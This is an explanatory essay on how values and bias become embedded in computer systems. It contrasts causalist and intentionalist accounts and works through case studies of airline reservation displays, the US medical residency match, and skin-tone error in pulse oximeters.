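# Embedded values in computer systems: causalist and intentionalist accounts

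## What does it mean for a computer system to have values built in?

Philosophers of technology call a value "embedded" when it belongs to an artifact itself, and not only to how people use it. The values are broad goods such as privacy, fairness or safety, and the artifacts range from sea dikes to search engines. Computer systems have drawn particular attention since the late 1990s, partly because users cannot see much of what a program does.

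Software that leaks personal data is an everyday example. A calendar program might send its user's contact list to an outside company every time it starts, whether the user is planning a wedding or running a dental practice. Neither user is misusing the program, so it would be odd to blame the leak on how it is used. In *Values in Technology and Disclosive Computer Ethics*, Brey (2009) places the fault in the program, arguing that spyware-laden software tends to harm privacy in all of its typical uses, so harm to privacy is one of its embedded disvalues. Defenders of the neutrality thesis, who hold that only people and their uses of things carry values, would instead blame a person.

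Now suppose that nobody at the company knew about the leak, because it comes from borrowed code that no one there had inspected. Is harm to privacy still built into the calendar, or does the calendar merely have a bad effect? Philosophers who agree that technology is not neutral answer this differently, depending on what they take an embedded value to be.

### What the words mean

An artefact is a thing that people made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* adds that people make technical artefacts to serve a purpose, which rules out by-products and waste such as sawdust, which a carpenter expects but has no purpose for. Software is made for a purpose, so it qualifies. What an artefact is therefore depends partly on its maker's intentions. A piece of steel, for example, is a knife partly because of what its maker meant it for. Causalists and intentionalists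 can both accept this, but they disagree about whether an artefact's values must also depend on its maker's intentions.

Brey starts from the act of valuing, which means finding something good in some way. People value all kinds of things, but a value in the philosopher's sense is a quality that is both general and ideal, like justice or generosity. A disvalue is a general quality that people consider bad, like injustice or avarice. Because values are ideals, the world matches them only to a degree. Freedom, for example, is never fully realised because nobody is completely free of constraints, so an artefact can only help or hinder it. Some values, such as beauty and efficiency, are not moral, though most of the literature on computers concerns moral values.

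In *Can technology embody values?*, a chapter of Kroes and Verbeek's *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*, Kroes and van de Poel (2014) hold that people have reasons to respond favourably to a valuable thing, for instance by admiring it or looking after it. These reasons must come from the thing itself. Someone who has promised to hand over a vase tomorrow has a reason to guard it tonight, but that reason comes from the promise and would hold even if the vase were ugly. This gives some content to the phrase "belongs to the artefact itself", which is otherwise less precise than it sounds. If the only reason to object to a program is something outside it, such as one customer's malicious use, the disvalue is also outside it.

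A norm, unlike a value, is a rule about what is forbidden, obligatory or allowed. Norms often rest on values. For example, "Do not pass on personal information without consent" rests on the value of privacy. Artefacts can carry norms as well as values. Brey's example is a web browser that a user has set to refuse cookies, the small files websites use to keep track of visitors. The browser enforces the norm that websites should not collect information about their visitors, and so promotes privacy.

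Brey defines an embedded value as an artefact's built-in tendency to promote or harm the realisation of a value, where this tendency appears systematically in the artefact's central uses. Central uses are the common, accepted uses that explain why people keep making the artefact. For example, keeping appointments is a central use of a calendar program, but testing a new laptop's battery is not. Other authors use "embodied" to mean the same as "embedded".

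"Built in" is a figure of speech that has caused some needless argument. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) points out that no one in the debate thinks values are literally inside technology. Justice, for example, holds between persons, so no one could find it by taking a machine apart, and failing to find it there doesn't refute either side. People who deny that technology is value-neutral also have to show that a technology's design, taken by itself, already gives good reason to expect its effects to align with a value or, for a disvalue, to conflict with one.

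An embedded value also does not make a machine a moral agent. Brey states explicitly that computer systems with embedded values do not perform moral actions, deserve praise or blame, or bear responsibility. Some philosophers go further than Brey. Bruno Latour treats human and technological agency as symmetrical, and Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders defend a kind of moral agency that requires no mind. These are additional claims, however, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that calling technologies moral agents is often only an emphatic way of denying that they are neutral. A technology can be value-laden because it makes some actions easier and others harder, without being an agent. Kroes and Verbeek accordingly describe embodied values as the less revolutionary option, at least at first sight. In the calendar case, then, any blame falls on people, but saying that the program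 has a disvalue built in does not settle which people, or whether anyone is to blame.

### What makes a value embedded, and how it got there

Two questions about the leaking calendar are easy to confuse. The first is what makes it true that harm to privacy is built into the program. The second is how the harm came to be there, whether through a decision to sell data, carelessness or bad luck.

Causalists and intentionalists disagree about whether a value's history helps determine if it is embedded in a system. For a causalist, an embedded value is like poison in a well. A chemist can establish that the water is poisonous by testing it, without knowing whether the arsenic came from a mine or a murderer. Similarly, the value's history is useful to anyone who wants to prevent the next case, but it has no bearing on whether the value is there. For an intentionalist, an embedded value is more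 like a counterfeit banknote, which could be physically identical to a genuine note and still be counterfeit because of who printed it. Part of the value's history helps make it what it is.

On the causalist account, an artefact has an embedded value or disvalue if it tends to promote or harm that value throughout its central uses. Its designers' intentions do not affect whether the value is embedded.

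On the intentionalist account, an artefact embodies a value only if it can serve that value in suitable circumstances, and can do so because its designers designed it for that value. A regular effect that nobody designed for may be very bad, but the artefact does not embody it as a disvalue.

The two accounts agree in more cases than one might expect:

| How the effect came about | Does a causalist count it as embedded? | Does an intentionalist? |
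|---|---|---|
| Deliberately: the designers aimed at it, and normal use brings it about | Yes | Yes |
| By accident: nobody aimed at it, and normal use brings it about | Yes | No |
| The designers aimed at it, but normal use does not bring it about | No | No |

On either account, good intentions are not enough to build a value into a system. Kroes and van de Poel give the example of a pacemaker. People have reason to cherish one that its designers made to save lives. They don't have reason to cherish one so poorly designed that it is more likely to kill than to save lives, though they might still admire what its designers were trying to do.

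Causalists and intentionalists disagree about unintended effects. The calendar with the borrowed code has an embedded disvalue on the causalist account but not on the intentionalist one. An intentionalist can still call the leak harmful and demand that the company withdraw the program immediately, while insisting that the harm is a side-effect. Brey, by contrast, defines an embedded value before explaining how artefacts acquire one. His explanation borrows from work on bias by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, who trace bias to attitudes and institutions that predate the system, to technical constraints, or to a mismatch between the system and its later setting. He therefore concludes that "embedded values are not necessarily a reflection of the values of designers". An intentionalist could accept every fact in this analysis and still reject the conclusion.

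Even the deliberate cases are less clear-cut than a table suggests. A company that writes spyware to sell contact lists wants money, and its managers could say that nobody there intended to harm privacy. Kroes and van de Poel say that pollution results from the design of cars but is not intended, at least in the common sense of the word. The loss of privacy is probably different, because exhaust fumes do not help a driver get to work, whereas the transfer of contacts is what the spyware company is selling. Still, the intentionalist, unlike the causalist, needs an argument about how much the phrase "designed for" covers.

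### Where the idea and the labels come from

The idea that computer systems can have values built in grew out of the political scientist Langdon Winner's 1980 argument that artefacts have politics. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his view, some technologies require certain social arrangements or fit them closely. Nuclear energy, for example, seems to need a strong central authority to manage it. Other technologies are political because of how particular people designed and deployed them. Winner's best-known example of this is the low bridges that the city builder Robert Moses put over the parkways of Long Island.

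Brey credits Nissenbaum with first formulating, in 1998, an approach to computer ethics based on embedded values. In *How Computer Systems Embody Values*, Nissenbaum (2001) divided existing work on the ethics of information technology into two groups, according to whether the values of the technology itself were part of the controversy. By then, whether a machine could have values had become a research topic of its own.

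Brey (2000), in *Disclosive Computer Ethics*, took up the idea of built-in values and presented the moral properties of technology as an extension of the political ones that Winner described. He complained that computer ethics dealt with practices already in dispute, such as hacking and software theft, and took the machines for granted as neutral tools. Search engines, for example, looked innocuous until Lucas Introna and Nissenbaum argued that search algorithms often discriminate among the sites they list. Brey wanted ethicists to look for the moral features of systems that nobody was arguing about yet, which he called "disclosive" work.

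The word "causalist" is also his. By 2009 he thought the literature was still somewhat vague about what it means for an artefact to have an embedded value, and he named his own answer the "causalist conception" because it ties values to an artefact's causal capacities. He contrasted it with an "expressive conception" rather than with intentionalism. On the expressive conception, artefacts carry values as symbols do. A brand of computer can stand for success, and the characters in a game can reveal racial prejudice, whether or not they help bring about what they express.

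The term "intentionalist" is less established. It is a convenient label for Kroes and van de Poel's view, though they do not call it that. They write that an artefact has to meet an "intentional condition" as well as a condition about its physical properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "intentionalist" for criteria of moral agency, which is a different subject. The philosopher Michael Klenk, who criticises Kroes and van de Poel's view, calls it the "intentional history account", and Kroes and van de Poel themselves use the phrase "intentional history" when they discuss Moses's bridges. In *Artifacts and affordances*, Tollon (2021) agrees with Klenk that accounts based on designed properties have shortcomings.

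Brey was looking for tendencies that had gone unnoticed, often by the designers as well, and a definition that required intent would have excluded much of what he hoped to find. Kroes and van de Poel wanted to defend value-sensitive design, a method that Friedman and others had developed for deliberately building moral values into technology. The method rests on a mistake if artefacts cannot embody values, so to defend it they needed only some clear examples of artefacts that do. Sea dikes are one example, since engineers design them for safety and they do keep people safe. Kroes and van de Poel therefore considered only intentionally designed features, remarking that such examples are enough to refute neutrality even if unintentionally designed features exist too.

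In a footnote, Kroes and van de Poel call their conditions sufficient for an artefact to embody a value and leave open whether they are also necessary. If the conditions are only sufficient, their chapter does not contradict Brey, because an artefact might still embody a value that nobody designed for. The conflict arises on a stronger reading, on which an artefact embodies a value only if somebody designed for it. Klenk reads the account this way, and "intentionalist" refers to this stronger version.

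## How does bias enter a computer system without anyone intending it?

Borrowed code that nobody inspected is only one way that unplanned harm can get into a program. The computer scientist Batya Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum give a fuller list in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), which Brey treats as the start of research on values in information technology.

Friedman and Nissenbaum examined 17 computer systems from banking, commerce, computer science, education, medicine and law, mostly through published accounts by others. When they found bias, they traced its source. They then grouped the sources into broader categories, which they revised as they applied them to more systems. This is a sensible way to discover how bias gets in, but it doesn't show how common each route is, because the 17 systems were not a random sample.

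### What counts as bias

Friedman and Nissenbaum call a computer system biased only if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some individuals or groups in favour of others. Discrimination is unfair, on their definition, when a system denies someone an opportunity or a good, or gives them a bad outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. They wanted a word for a moral fault, so their definition is narrower than the ordinary sense of "bias", which covers any slant, including unobjectionable ones such as a shopper's habit of passing over bruised apples.

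Their test case is a program that advises a lender on credit applications. If it turns down people who have consistently failed to pay their bills, it systematically discriminates against them, but it is not biased, because a lender has good reason to avoid such customers. It would be biased if it gave poor ratings to people with ethnic surnames, because a surname has no bearing on whether someone should get a loan.

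Suppose a random glitch corrupts the file of an applicant with an ethnic surname and lowers her rating. The program has treated her unfairly, but another glitch would be no more likely to affect her or people like her than anyone else, so the program is unreliable but not biased. Friedman and Nissenbaum illustrate the opposite case with an example from the Gulf War of 1991. American Patriot missiles relied on an internal clock whose error grew the longer the system ran. They became steadily worse at intercepting Iraqi Scuds, and at least 28 Americans died at Dhahran as a result. This error was systematic and much more serious than a bad credit rating, but it falls outside the definition of bias because it did not involve unfairness.

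The definition does not refer to anyone's intentions. An investigator could establish the pattern by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the surname and counting the refusals. Deciding whether the grounds are inappropriate requires moral argument, and people will disagree about something like a home address, which may help to predict repayment but may also correlate with race. Neither step requires knowing what the programmers intended. Friedman and Nissenbaum treat intent as relevant to where a bias came from, and they distinguish three origins.

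### Preexisting bias

A preexisting bias exists independently of the system, and usually before it. It may come from an individual with real influence over the design, such as the client who commissions the software, or from an organisation, a legal system or a culture.

A lender might believe that people from certain neighbourhoods are bad risks. If its loan program gives certain home addresses a negative weight because of this belief, a reliable payer who lives at one of those addresses will get a poor rating. The bias is deliberate if the lender knows what the weight is for. But the loan officers may have followed a rule of thumb for years without examining it, and a programmer may simply have coded what they said they did. Friedman and Nissenbaum allow for both cases, and add that a preexisting bias can enter a system even when everyone involved means well.

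Their example of a program based on the British Nationality Act of 1981 shows that programmers can introduce bias without ill will. Researchers had translated the Act into logical rules so that a computer could work out whether someone was a British citizen. The Act counted a woman as the mother of all her children but a man as the father of his legitimate children only. A correct translation had to include this rule, so the program would reject a claim to citizenship that ran through an unmarried father. The lawmakers had presumably intended the rule, but the programmers intended only to translate the Act accurately, which meant reproducing its bias. If the law changes, such a program will also keep applying the old rule until somebody edits it.

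Culture can also introduce bias through assumptions that designers share. Friedman and Nissenbaum mention educational software that appeals more to boys than to girls. Even if nobody on a team has any view about girls and arithmetic, they might all assume that children enjoy shooting games and offer one as the reward for a correct sum. The girls in the class might then practise less.

### Technical bias

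Some biases come from a computer's technical limits, or from the work of making a problem fit the computer. Friedman and Nissenbaum describe a database that matches donated organs with patients who need a transplant. More patients may be suitable than fit on one screen, so the system has to display some of them first. If the person making the match tends to choose from the first screen, the patients listed there have a systematic advantage over those on later screens. The designers had no opinion about who deserved an organ, but the screen was small and they had to list the names in some order.

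A rule chosen for convenience can also introduce bias unintentionally. Suppose several aeroplanes are ready for take-off at about the same time, and a scheduling program breaks the tie by listing the airlines alphabetically. This is harmless on a single afternoon, but over a year the airlines at the end of the alphabet are repeatedly made to wait, which is unfair because a company's name is no reason to delay its passengers.

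Perhaps the clearest case of bias without intent involves random numbers. A clinic with too little of a scarce drug might let a computer choose the recipients at random so that no one is favoured. But computers usually produce "random" numbers by calculation, and the calculation can be faulty. In Friedman and Nissenbaum's example, the fault leads the program to favour people near the end of the database, even though its designers meant it to be fair.

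The last technical source of bias is the attempt to turn human judgement into something a computer can process. A legal program that advises defendants on whether to accept a plea bargain might treat the law as a set of unambiguous rules. But prosecutors and judges interpret the law in context and sometimes show mercy. The program's advice will therefore be worse for defendants whose best hope lies in that discretion, even though the programmers left it out only because they could not express it as rules.

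People can knowingly keep a technical bias that nobody intended, without any change to the code. Suppose a small airline complains about the delays caused by the alphabetical rule, and the airport keeps the rule because changing it is a nuisance. Friedman and Nissenbaum's categories are based on where a bias began, so they don't distinguish a bias that nobody has noticed from one that someone has chosen to keep.

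### Emergent bias

An inspector who knew what to look for could, in principle, find a preexisting or technical bias as soon as a system was finished. An emergent bias appears only in use, typically some time later, when knowledge, the population or people's values have changed, or when the system reaches users it was not made for.

One of Friedman and Nissenbaum's examples is a medical program that advises on treating AIDS but cannot take in new discoveries. Its advice may be the best available when it goes into service, but as research advances, patients with certain symptoms get outdated treatment because the program has not changed. In another example, a bank installs a cash machine in a neighbourhood where most people cannot read, and the machine relies heavily on written instructions. A third is a mathematics game that rewards pupils for beating one another. It might suit the classrooms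 its designers knew but put off children from a culture that values cooperation over competition.

Designers can hardly intend an effect that depends on circumstances they did not foresee. But whoever chose where to put the cash machine may have known the neighbourhood well. If emergent bias involves a deliberate act, that act tends to occur when the system is deployed.

The boundary of this category is blurry. In the neighbourhood it was designed for, the cash machine was just as useless to people who couldn't read, but there were fewer of them and nobody had thought about them. One could equally say that the designers built in an old assumption about bank customers, which would make the bias a preexisting one that the new location exposed.

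### Airline reservation displays

Friedman and Nissenbaum open their paper with the systems that travel agents used to find and book flights. An agent typed in a customer's requirements, and the system searched a database of many airlines' flights and displayed the results in order. Sabre, which American Airlines owned, and Apollo, which United owned, dominated the market in the 1980s.

Friedman and Nissenbaum single out a ranking rule that favoured "on-line" flights, the trade's term for journeys with every leg on the same airline. They imagine a traveller going from Phoenix to London who flies to New York with American and can continue with either American or British Airways. She has to change planes and go through customs either way, so the two options are equally convenient, but the system ranked the American flight higher. The rule put foreign airlines with few or no flights inside the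 United States, and domestic airlines that did not fly abroad, at the same disadvantage on route after route.

The small screen made the bias worse. Friedman and Nissenbaum report that each screen showed two to five options and that agents made 90 per cent of their bookings from the first screen. Technical bias therefore contributed, because on a small screen the rule that orders the options determines which airlines get most of the bookings. Friedman and Nissenbaum also use the on-line rule to illustrate emergent bias. If a group of purely domestic airlines had built a system with this rule for themselves, it would have treated them all alike. If international airlines had then joined, the same rule, unchanged, would have put them at a disadvantage.

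A rule of this kind can have an innocent history, but that of Sabre and Apollo was mostly not innocent. When United challenged a federal ban on biased displays, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, in *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B.* (1985), explained one of the devices with a hypothetical case. A customer wants to fly from Denver to New York at around noon. Frontier has a flight at 12:00, and United has an identical one at 12:25. United's system adds a 30-minute "penalty" to Frontier's flight and ranks it as though it left at 12:30, so the United flight comes first. The screen still shows the true departure times, and an alert agent will not be fooled, but many customers don't care about 25 minutes. By the court's count, a screen had room for only eight flights, so penalties like this could also push a rival's flight onto the next screen, which an agent might never open.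 No technical constraint requires a penalty on competitors.

The president of American Airlines removed most of the remaining doubt that the bias was deliberate. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) describes how American's employees noticed that agents tended to pick the first flight listed, even when it was not the best one, and developed what they called "screen science" to exploit this. Robert Crandall, the president, told Congress that preferential display of American's flights, and the market share it brought, was "the competitive raison d'etre" for creating the system. In March 1985, a few months after the federal rules took effect, Dole (1985), in *Statement by Secretary of Transportation Elizabeth Hanford Dole on Computerized Reservation Systems*, announced that United, American and TWA intended to do away with "deliberate bias" in their displays, which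 implies that such bias had existed.

The value of the bias is less certain. The court referred to millions of dollars in extra passenger revenue. According to *Airline Competition* (1986), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, a 1983 analysis for United found that having a travel agency on Apollo instead of another airline's system raised United's revenue by 13 per cent. United argued that only about half of this was added sales, and that the rest was business it would otherwise have lost to the rival whose system the agency used. GAO thought the evidence was too thin for an estimate of its own.

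This makes the penalties in the airline displays a bad example of bias without intent. The preference for on-line flights is harder to judge, because many travellers dislike changing airlines, and a designer with no stake might have adopted it for their sake. However, Sandvig and colleagues quote a Harvard Law Review article explaining that Sabre could favour American through criteria that matched the distinctive features of American's own flights, such as where they connected. A reasonable-looking rule can be a tool for self-dealing, and someone who saw only the code could not tell whether it was. The US Department of Transportation avoided this problem by requiring each system to offer at least one display without the on-line preference, regardless of the reason for the preference (Federal Register, 1997).

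Part of the owners' advantage was probably accidental. A later GAO report found that an airline and its reservation system often shared hardware and software, which could make booking the owner's flights easier and more reliable than booking other airlines' flights. United and American had built their systems for travel agents on top of their internal ones, which would create this advantage without any plan to hurt competitors. System owners and other airlines generally agreed that such differences, to the extent they existed, should be eliminated. The U.S. Department of Justice, however, expected biased displays to return if the rules against them lapsed, as one would predict when someone profits from the bias. The American rules have been narrower since 2016, when *Enhancing Airline Passenger Protections III*, published in the Federal Register, set out a ban on undisclosed bias in online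 displays that cover several airlines.

### Matching medical graduates to hospitals

New doctors in the United States find their first hospital posts, called residencies, through a central clearing house, the National Resident Matching Program. Roth and Peranson explain in *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians* that it exists because, by the 1940s, hospitals were competing for students so early that the two sides typically signed contracts two years before the job began. Since the early 1950s, students and hospitals have instead interviewed each other and then submitted ranked lists, which a fixed procedure turns into appointments. The program fills about 20,000 posts a year.

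Critics charged that the procedure favoured hospitals over students. Friedman and Nissenbaum explain the charge with the simplest case in which the two sides want different things. There are two hospitals, H1 and H2, with one post each, and two students, S1 and S2.

| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital H1 | S1 | S2 |
| Hospital H2 | S2 | S1 |
| Student S1 | H2 | H1 |
| Student S2 | H1 | H2 |

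Suppose the hospitals make the offers. Each starts at the top of its list, and a student may hold the best offer so far while waiting for a better one. H1 makes an offer to S1, and H2 to S2. Each student has one offer and keeps it. No hospital has a vacancy left, so the procedure stops. Both hospitals have their first choice, and both students have their second.

Now the preference lists stay the same, but the students apply first and each hospital holds the best application it has received so far. S1 applies to H2 and S2 applies to H1. Each hospital has one post and one applicant, so the procedure again stops after one round. This time both students get their first choice and both hospitals get their second.

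Both of these results are "stable", which is the usual test of a matching. A matching is stable if no student and hospital would both rather have each other than the match they were given. When the hospitals make the offers, S1 would prefer H2, but H2 already has S2, whom it prefers. When the students apply, H1 would prefer S1, but S1 is happy at H2. Stability matters because clearing houses that produce unstable matchings have mostly failed. A simple market like this one always has one stable matching that is best for all the hospitals and one that is best for all the students, and the side that makes the offers gets the one that is best for it.

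The students had a possible way out, which worried their advisers. Suppose the hospitals make the offers and S1 lists only H2, pretending that H1 is unacceptable. H1 makes an offer to S1, who turns it down, so H1 makes an offer to S2. S2 was holding an offer from H2 but prefers H1, and switches. H2 now has a vacancy and makes an offer to S1. Both students get their first choice because S1 lied. The lie is risky, though, because if H2 had been unwilling to take S1, the student would have ended up with no job.

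*The Effects of the Change in the NRMP Matching Algorithm* (Roth and Peranson, 1997) reports that the angriest critics suspected bad faith behind the procedure's favouring of hospitals, while defenders thought the procedure had evolved from ordinary recruitment, in which employers make offers and applicants answer them. If the defenders were right, the bias was preexisting and entered when somebody turned a familiar custom into a sequence of steps. The dates fit the defenders' account, since the original procedure is from 1951 and the first formal study of such procedures, by the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley, appeared in 1962. The people who set up the match may well not have known how much could depend on which side made the offers, though they could have suspected it without a theorem.

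Under Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition, the favouritism counts as bias only if it was also unfair. A rule that settles every conflict of this kind in the hospitals' favour needs some justification. One side has to move first, and it is normal for the employer to do so, but custom is a weak justification when the order could have been reversed.

Married couples also complained about the medical residency match, which placed one partner first and then fitted the other around that choice. When the match began, few women went to medical school, so few couples were looking for two posts close together. The number of couples grew as more women enrolled, and Friedman and Nissenbaum count the procedure's effect on them as emergent bias. For example, a couple might both be able to get good posts in Chicago, while Boston has a wonderful post for him and a dismal one for her. They would choose Chicago,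 but a procedure that places him first sends them both to Boston.

Later versions of the match let couples rank pairs of posts together, which deals with that problem. But Roth and Peranson point out that once some applicants want linked posts, there may be no stable matching for any procedure to find. In practice the match had found one every year since at least the mid-1970s. Still, the couples' trouble came partly from outdated assumptions about medical students and partly from the mathematics of the problem.

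### How many doctors did it affect?

In the autumn of 1995 the board of the match commissioned a procedure in which applicants would make the first move, and a study comparing it with the old one. Alvin Roth, an economist, and Elliott Peranson, who worked for a company that specialised in matching services, did the study. Peranson was hardly a neutral outsider, since he had taken part in the published dispute about the old procedure earlier that year, but their method was simple enough for others to check. They ran both procedures on the ranked lists that every applicant and hospital had submitted in 1987 and in each year from 1993 to 1996, and compared the results.

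Fewer than one applicant in a thousand, or fewer than 20 in a match of 20,000, would have received a different post. Most of them, though not all, did better under the new procedure, in which applicants propose first. About 0.5 per cent of residency programs would have had a different result, usually by just one doctor. Most of these programs did better under the old procedure, as the theory predicts, but in 1994 and 1996 slightly more of them would have preferred the new one. Such exceptions occur because some posts are linked. A doctor who moves up to her first choice may need a preliminary year at another hospital, where she displaces another applicant. That applicant does worse, while the hospital does better.

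Students might already have been shortening their lists to beat the system, in which case the two procedures could agree on the submitted lists but differ on what people really wanted. To test this, Roth and Peranson simulated markets in which they generated the true preferences themselves. Each applicant ranked 15 positions, a realistic number, and had more than 10,000 competitors. Even when preferences were entirely unrelated to one another, which left plenty of room for conflict, fewer than 0.1 per cent of applicants got different results under the two procedures. The figure was about 2 per cent in a market of about 100 positions with no more than 10 on each list, so the choice of procedure mattered somewhat more for small specialties.

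The hand-worked example exaggerates the effect because all four parties rank each other and their wishes are exactly opposed. A real student can interview at only a few of several thousand programs, and students and programs tend to agree about who is desirable. Both facts reduce the number of stable matchings, and when there is only one, the result is the same whichever side goes first. The critics were right about which side the algorithm favoured, and this could be worked out from the algorithm alone. Finding out whether the advantage was large required running the algorithm on real lists.

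Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition has no size threshold, so a tilt that affects 20 people a year can still count as bias if it is systematic and unfair. The board evidently thought the tilt worth removing, since it voted for the new procedure in May 1997. Applicants have made the first move since the March 1998 match.

### From bias to values in general

Bias always involves a comparison between groups, but many values do not. A program that leaks everybody's data, for example, treats all its users equally badly. Brey argues that Friedman and Nissenbaum's three origins of bias apply to embedded values of every kind. His examples of technical origins include engineering methods that don't allow for adequate security, so that a system repeatedly exposes private information, and simplified models of the world that limit what users can choose to do. Good values can arise in the same ways.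 A firm might design a shop's till to keep no record of who bought what because storage is expensive, and the till would then protect customers' privacy even though the designers were only trying to save money.

The extension works less well for emergent values, because Brey ties an embedded value to an artefact's central uses, and using one badly placed cash machine is not a central use of cash machines. He says that built-in consequences are relative to typical uses and settings, so he could reply that a value becomes embedded once the new setting becomes typical. But then an artefact can gain or lose an embedded value without any change to the artefact itself.

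Brey concludes that embedded values need not match the designers' own. Even when they do, the designers have often embedded them unintentionally, as a programmer who shares a client's prejudices might. Brey thinks designers can also embed values on purpose if they understand how values get into artefacts and can anticipate well enough who will use the system and in what setting. The inventors of the residency match, for example, would have needed to anticipate a mathematical result from 1962 and the arrival of large numbers of women in medical schools.

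## What has been measured in software and hardware that was biased by accident?

Neither the residency match nor the clinic with the faulty random numbers was deliberately biased, but the clinic has much less of an excuse. In 1951 nobody could have tested the match on the married couples who would enter it decades later, whereas the clinic could run its program ten thousand times and count the winners.

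The difference lies in what the makers knew or could have found out. There are roughly four grades:

| Grade | Example | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended: the makers wanted the effect | United's 30-minute penalty on rival flights | Memos, testimony, or a rule that has no other plausible purpose |
| Foreseen and accepted: they expected the effect and went ahead anyway | An airport that keeps its alphabetical rule after a small airline complains | Proof that somebody told them, or that they worked it out |
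| Discoverable: they did not know, but ordinary testing would have revealed it | The clinic's faulty random numbers | A cheap test, available at the time, that they did not run |
| Unforeseeable: no test available at the time would have revealed it | Arguably, the match's trouble with couples | Proof that the cause arose, or became knowable, only later |

A product's grade can change even if its design doesn't. If a bias is discoverable and someone publishes the test that reveals it, a maker who reads the results and keeps selling the product has accepted the bias.

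### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter is the clip that a nurse puts on a patient's finger to estimate oxygen saturation, the percentage of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. It shines red and infrared light through the finger. Haemoglobin absorbs the two colours in different proportions depending on whether it is carrying oxygen. Each heartbeat pushes a little extra blood into the finger, so the device compares the pulsing part of each signal with the steady part and computes a ratio:

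R = (pulsing red ÷ steady red) ÷ (pulsing infrared ÷ steady infrared)

Takuo Aoyagi, who thought of pulse oximetry in 1974, assumed that arterial blood is the only thing in the finger whose light absorption varies with the pulse. Absorption by skin pigment does not vary this way, so a designer could reasonably have expected its effect to cancel out.

The device converts R into a percentage using a curve that the makers fitted to data from human volunteers. They lowered the volunteers' oxygen in a laboratory and recorded which values of R went with which saturations. An R of 1.0, for example, corresponds to 85 per cent. Bickler and Tremper (2022), in *The Pulse Oximeter Is Amazing, but Not Perfect*, think it likely that early human testing involved almost all White patients. They explain that a red diode emits a spread of wavelengths and that melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs the shorter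 ones more strongly. Dark skin therefore changes the light slightly, which changes R, so dark-skinned patients need a different curve. The bias came from the decision to fit one curve to a narrow group of people and use it for everybody.

Putcha, Schichlein and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry*, tested this explanation on Hampshire pigs, which have both dark and pale skin. The red signal responded less to changes in oxygen under dark skin. The same blood flows under both kinds of skin, so differences in age or illness between individuals could not explain the result. The experiment supports the mechanism, but it used a purpose-built sensor on pigs, so it does not measure the size of the error in hospitals.

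Between January and July 2020, the University of Michigan Hospital recorded 10,789 pairs of measurements from 1,333 White and 276 Black patients who were receiving extra oxygen. Each pair consisted of an oximeter reading and an arterial blood test taken no more than ten minutes apart. When the oximeter showed 92 to 96 per cent, the blood test showed less than 88 per cent in 11.7 per cent of the pairs from Black patients and 3.6 per cent of those from White patients. This dangerous shortage of oxygen, hidden by the oximeter reading, is called occult hypoxaemia. Adjusting for age, sex and the state of the patient's circulation made almost no difference. In intensive care units at 178 hospitals in 2014 and 2015, the figures were 17.0 per cent for Black patients and 6.2 per cent for White patients.

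The rates are lower in some other settings. Bickler and Tremper discuss a study of 46,000 patients under anaesthesia, in which occult hypoxaemia occurred in 2.1 per cent of Black patients, 1.8 per cent of Hispanic patients and 1.1 per cent of White patients. The Black patients were ten years older on average and more often had diabetes or kidney failure. Bickler and Tremper suspect that age and illness weakened the circulation in these patients' fingers and made the calibration error worse. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, a study of US veterans' hospitals, found the racial difference on general wards too.

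All these hospital studies used recorded race as a stand-in for skin colour. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) measured skin colour directly with a handheld instrument. They tested five cheap fingertip models that England's National Health Service had given to covid patients for home use. Between 2022 and 2024 they collected 11,018 paired measurements from 903 patients in 24 intensive care units, deliberately recruiting many people with darker skin. At the same true saturation, all five models gave higher readings on dark skin than on light skin, by an average of 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points.

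A difference of about a percentage point matters because patients act on thresholds. Patients in the home scheme were told to seek medical help at 94 per cent or below and to go to an emergency department at 92. Martin and colleagues therefore counted how often a device showed more than 94 when the true figure was 92 or less. On the model that missed the most cases, this happened 26.9 per cent of the time for a patient with light skin and 62.2 per cent for a patient with dark skin.

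The same upward shift gave dark-skinned patients fewer false alarms and could make their readings more accurate at high saturations, where all five models tended to read too low. Martin and colleagues therefore reject the view that oximeters simply work worse on dark skin. But a missed shortage of oxygen is usually worse than a false alarm, so the shift is still bad for these patients on balance. The study's main weakness is that its patients were critically ill. Poor circulation exaggerates the effect of skin tone, and most people using the clips at home would have had better circulation.

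How much harm this has done is less certain. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, found that patients with occult hypoxaemia fare worse than those without it. However, the studies were too few and differed too much to support firm conclusions about racial differences in harm.

### What the oximeter makers knew

There is no sign that anybody wanted oximeters to fail on dark skin, but the possibility that skin colour might matter was known. In the 1940s Julius Comroe tested whether clinicians could spot a lack of oxygen by looking at the patient. According to Bickler and Tremper, he used White subjects and recognised that darker skin would make the task harder.

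The test that revealed the bias in pulse oximeters was also small. Bickler, Feiner and Severinghaus (2005), in *Effects of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy at low saturation*, lowered the blood oxygen of 11 volunteers with dark skin and 10 with light skin, and compared oximeter readings with blood samples. When the true saturation was between 60 and 70 per cent, the devices read 3.56 points too high on average in the dark-skinned group and 0.37 points too high in the light-skinned group. Makers already used volunteers and low-oxygen air to calibrate their products, so they could have found the bias just by choosing different volunteers. The original bias therefore belongs in the discoverable grade.

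The report of the 2005 experiment also named the products, which came from Nellcor, Novametrix and Nonin. The problem may have been known before then. Bickler and Tremper date its identification to 2005, but the advocacy group Public Citizen cites research published in 1991, and a medical journal commentary covered in Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* dates the first reports to nearly 40 years ago. Whichever date is right, companies kept selling oximeters for many years after the error was reported in print.

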